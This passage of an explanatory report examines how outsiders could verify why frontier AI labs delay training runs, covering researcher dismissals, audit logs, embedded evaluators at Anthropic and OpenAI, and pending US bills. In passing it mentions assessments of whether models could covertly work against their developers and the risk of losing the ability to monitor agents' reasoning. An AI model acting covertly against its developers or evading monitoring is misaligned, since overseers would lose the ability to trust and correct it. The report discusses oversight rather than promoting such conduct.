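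The researchers give a very different account. Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post as adding, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Korbak thinks the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

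The public evidence can't settle who is right, and both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to brief outside investigators can easily break a rule about confidential information, especially if the rule is vague. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI seems to tolerate criticism. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. But to work out why a training run is late, an outsider needs facts about schedules, budgets and test results more than opinions, and the dismissals make sharing those facts look dangerous, whichever account of the dismissals is true.

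OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside auditors. Mowshowitz objects that the company would have said this whether or not it agreed, so only sacrifices or other credible signals could reassure the staff who remain. Outside scrutiny continued. Two weeks after the letter, METR and Redwood Research reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, and in November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors.

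A law could give employees some protection. A House discussion draft from June would apply the leading state rules against retaliation nationwide, according to a *Frequently Asked Questions* document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. But whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of danger or lawbreaking, and an employee who wanted to reveal that a "safety" delay was really caused by late chips might have neither to report.

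### Training plans and computing logs

Outsiders could learn a lot without relying on anyone's testimony. A lab could file a dated plan for each large training run with a third party, stating the start date, the amount of computing power and the conditions for going ahead. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that would not reveal the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

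A lab could abuse such a scheme by filing several plans and revealing only the convenient one, so the third party would have to accept only one plan per run and record every revision. The lab could also name an unrealistically early start date to make an ordinary delay look like restraint. Its past delays would help expose this. If its last ten runs started five weeks late on average, a six-week delay would be close to normal.

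Computing logs, which record the jobs that ran on each group of chips, would supply some of the missing evidence about particular delays. They would show whether the chips freed by OpenAI's July shutdown sat idle or were used to serve customers or test safeguards. They could also show whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait.

The lab decides what to call each job, so an auditor would have to check the code in a sample of jobs to see what they do. Publishing raw logs would reveal a great deal to competitors, but an auditor could read them in private and publish only totals, such as the share of a paused run's chips that were reassigned to serving customers.

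### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei's September essay proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. The two companies have since put quite different arrangements in place:

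| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees, plus SecureBio and Faculty with less access | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | A separate, agreed question for each assessor |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the systems its risk teams use | Selected models, data, records and staff; no internal Slack |
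| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may speak to pre-approved staff and ask for others |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; METR can challenge redactions publicly | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to what Amodei promised. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged material remain off limits. Excluding privileged material makes motives harder to establish, because a company preparing to sell shares will have discussed the wording of any delay with its lawyers.

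Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Faculty belongs to Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid for the work, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they evaluate.

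OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is much narrower than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

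The programme could still produce valuable results. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may be the one the company held back in the summer. METR will see intermediate versions of the model and the monitoring records, which could help it judge whether the run was safe to continue but wouldn't show why the company had held it back.

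Apollo's terms show the problem with testimony. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a run was delayed for lack of money, OpenAI could decline to confirm it, and Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined.

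Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though checking this was the main purpose of the original proposal. This omission is the largest gap between what Altman promised and what OpenAI has delivered.

Wider access would also give evaluators more than they can read. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

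### Government evaluators

All of this access is voluntary. As one reader commented on a post by the AI Futures Project, it "can disappear exactly when it starts to matter". Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that under voluntary transparency companies decide how much they disclose, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The White House has since persuaded the main US developers to sign an accord on independent assessment. Its AI task force has given them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

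Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main bills now before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, but they differ in who would do the checking:

| Bill | Who evaluates | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Blocks dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
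| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to help answer the question. To cap the growth of capabilities or of the computing that goes into them, the government would need regular figures on both, and those would reveal a good deal about whether and how a lab had slowed. But most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

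Government evaluators may also learn things they can't tell the public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US office that tests frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Britain's equivalent had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would set the limits on capability growth.

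Anthropic's own draft bill would require less. It would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and would require evaluators to tell the government within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That reporting rule would not cover a misleading explanation for a delay, which is far less serious.

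### What full access can't settle

An evaluator who could read every message and attend every meeting would know what people said about a delay, but not whether finished safeguards would have ended it, because that situation never occurred. People are often wrong about what they would have done. They may also write more carefully once they know an evaluator is reading.

Sometimes events come close to running the experiment. If Anthropic's security work and the last of its SpaceX chips are ready at different times, the start date will carry information:

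| Security work finishes | Last chips arrive | Run starts | Likelier reason for the final wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | January | December | Security |
| December | January | January | Chips |
| January | December | January | Security |
| January | December | December | Chips |
| January | January | January | Either or both |

METR's team inside Anthropic may be able to see all three dates, but the public would probably see none of them. The result would cover only the last few weeks of the wait, because a lab could start out waiting for chips and end up waiting for security. In the bottom row, each obstacle was enough to stop the run by itself, so there might be no single reason for even a fully informed evaluator to find.

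### Whether policy needs the motive

Perhaps policymakers should judge labs by what they do and ignore their motives, which are so hard to establish. A stolen model is equally dangerous whether its developer neglected security out of greed or carelessness, and a delay that leaves time to fix security is useful even if the lab took it to save money. Inspectors can check whether a training cluster is isolated far more easily than what an executive was thinking, so a rule that rewarded good motives would mainly reward labs for describing their motives well.

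In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto similarly takes the worries in Amodei's September essay at face value, because a critic can find faults in the proposal without doubting that Amodei means it. Some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of the share sale, and others thought it was far too timid.

The argument for considering motives is that they help predict what a lab will do next. If safety work overruns, a lab waiting for it should keep waiting, but a lab waiting for money will start when the money arrives, even if the safeguards are unfinished. Governments that rely on voluntary restraint are assuming that labs are waiting for safety, so they have good reason to care about motives. A legal requirement to finish the safeguards first would make motives matter much less, because labs would have to wait either way.

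Motives also affect how urgent such a law seems. If legislators think a lab has slowed because research is yielding smaller gains, they may decide that they have years to spare. If it slowed because its models were improving faster than its safeguards, they have much less time. But an evaluator with access to unreleased models can estimate how fast they are improving more directly, as METR did at Anthropic, without asking why a lab slowed down.

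So rules about when a lab may start a training run are better based on what the lab does than on its motives, and measured progress is a better guide to how soon those rules are needed. Motive matters most while restraint is voluntary, as it still is in the United States. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".
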